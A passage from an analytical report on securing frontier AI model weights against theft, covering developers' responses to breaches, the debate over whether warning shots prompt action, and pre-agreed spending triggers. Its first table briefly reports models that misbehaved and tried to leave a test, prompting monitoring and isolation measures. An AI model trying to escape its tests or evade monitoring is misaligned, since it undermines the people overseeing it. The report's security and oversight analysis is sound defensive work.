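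The table sorts the main measures by how much they would hinder a thief who wanted the weights. The last column is a judgement.

| Measure | What prompted it | Value against a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and gives fewer accounts standing access to weights | Mostly its own forecast in April | High |
| OpenAI strengthens the protection and encryption of weights for its most capable models | Test results for Astra | High |
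| OpenAI tightens control over access to weights in its research systems | The Hugging Face incident and, separately, Astra | High |
| OpenAI isolates its research systems from the internet and from each other | The Hugging Face incident and, separately, Astra | Moderate, because it removes some routes |
| OpenAI monitors more of its models' reasoning and actions | The Hugging Face incident and, separately, Astra | Low against a human thief |
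| Anthropic stops models that try to leave a test | The July incidents | Low |

Some of the response did go toward protecting the weights. But among the measures that would help most against theft, the two with the clearest single cause came from forecasts of what models could do or which attackers they would attract. The measure that came only from the incidents was mainly meant to control a company's own models. That is a sensible response to models that misbehaved, but it also fits the worry that managers fix the problem they have just seen. This comparison relies on the companies' own descriptions, and neither company has published what it spent on protecting weights before and after July.

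### The dispute over AI warning shots

People concerned about AI disasters have argued for years about whether anyone would act on a warning shot. In 2022, Nate Soares was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) that governments would respond badly to such events. OpenAI later called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

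His evidence was COVID-19, which killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. He had advised people to press governments to ban gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities such as spreading more easily. He thought this would be much easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted the experiments, while enormous commercial interests favour rapid AI development. Since governments had done almost nothing about this research even after the pandemic, he saw little reason to expect them to restrain AI.

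In May 2025, about five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, a US executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy. This weakens the claim that governments cannot respond, but five years is far too long for an AI developer that expects someone to try to steal its model weights sooner.

Soares considered the reply that governments might need to do only a little for AI to go well, but did not find it convincing. He had some sympathy for another reply, that governments might listen better once sensible advisers had risen to senior positions, but doubted that such advisers have much effect.

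Readers who commented on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* also objected that COVID-19 is a single case, and that a government can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one. Several thought that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Others answered that the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted to stop smaller countries from getting the bomb and had the power to pressure them. No government has shown a comparable interest in slowing its own AI companies.

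The most important reply for model weights is that a warning shot can work without any government. It can convince a company's staff that a danger is real and help those who already wanted stronger protection to get it. A developer owns its weights and can secure them without a treaty or its rivals' agreement. OpenAI's pauses support this, since the company stopped valuable work within weeks without a new law requiring it to.

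Soares's point about commercial pressure still applies inside a company. Every month of additional security work may let a rival get ahead, and fear of that could limit how long a developer keeps funding the work. The reply is also weaker for protection against the most capable states. RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, so the speed of a government's response matters again at that level.

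Having a remedy ready also helps. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that turning a warning into policy may depend on whether a suitable response is available. Weight theft is a relatively hopeful case by that standard, because RAND has already published 262 controls for SL3. A frightened board could approve that list instead of first asking someone to write one.

But an available remedy is not always enough to prompt investment. The same work points out that after COVID-19, societies could have bought better protection against future pandemics, such as stocks of protective equipment, but largely did not. *OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, by Klycheva, James and colleagues, reviewed 21 biosecurity events and found that people usually recognized the warnings but rarely turned them into binding rules. It is a hackathon paper, so it adds only a little evidence.

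A shock can also lead to spending on the wrong thing. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and within a year the US Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses Sputnik to show that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts. But the money went toward faster progress. A government that learned of an attempt to steal an American model might similarly spend more on building the next model than on guarding it.

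### Deciding before the breach

A developer is more likely to respond well to a minor breach if it decides in advance which events will trigger funding for which controls. Managers would then choose before they have any reason to play down a particular event. They could also prepare contracts and designs early, which would make installation faster.

OpenAI already has such a trigger, based on its models' abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model crosses it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra crosses this threshold, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra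 that did not yet meet its stricter controls, which include stronger protection and encryption of weights.

This trigger has an advantage over one that depends on a breach, because the developer can test a model before anyone attacks it. A model with dangerous abilities is also more attractive to thieves, so protection increases with the motive for theft. But testing cannot detect an intruder already inside the company, so a developer needs both kinds of trigger.

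Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* instead sets a deadline, committing the company to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, including defences against theft of its weights, by 1 July 2027. The company hopes that publishing such goals will make its departments cooperate. It withholds some details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't check its progress as closely.

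A developer can revise its own commitments when priorities compete. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a research project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted to put those resources into the broader list. In October it said it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal but had not focused on matching physical security. Moving the deadline may well have been sensible, and Anthropic explained the change publicly.

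The table gives examples of triggers that a developer could adopt for its weights. The events and deadlines are illustrative.

| Event | Action within a day | Spending approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder reaches a system that can request files from the weight storage | Cut outgoing connections from the storage and replace every credential that opens it | A second person's approval and a speed limit for transfers at every site within 60 days |
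| Someone steals documents that describe the weight storage | Treat the theft as a first stage and search for a second intruder | Outside investigators on call, and a redesign of whatever the documents exposed |
| An outsider reports an intrusion that the developer's own staff missed | Search all systems for the same signs | New monitoring within 90 days, followed by an unannounced red-team exercise |
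| A peer confirms a theft of weights | Check whether the same route is open | Controls on that route before any new product work |
| None of these happens by a fixed date | None | The remaining SL3 controls |

Each event that triggers spending has to be one that an investigator can confirm. "A serious security incident" would be a poor trigger, because managers could argue that any particular breach was not serious. The person who classifies the event should not run a project that would lose money or time as a result. The board could keep the power to cancel the spending, as long as it must record its reasons.

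In the model's starting case, raising the chance of an adequate response from 30% to 80% would raise the overall chance of protection in time from 18% to 48%. Preparation that also cut installation from a year to three months would raise it to 52%. Doubling the share of minor breaches that the developer notices, with the response unchanged, would raise it only to 22%. Better detection is still essential when the minor breach is the first stage of a theft, because the developer must notice an intruder before it can expel them.

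The fixed date in the last row matters because the other events may never happen or may go unnoticed. Over two years, the starting figures give a developer a 67% chance of noticing no minor breach and an 18% chance of having its weights stolen.
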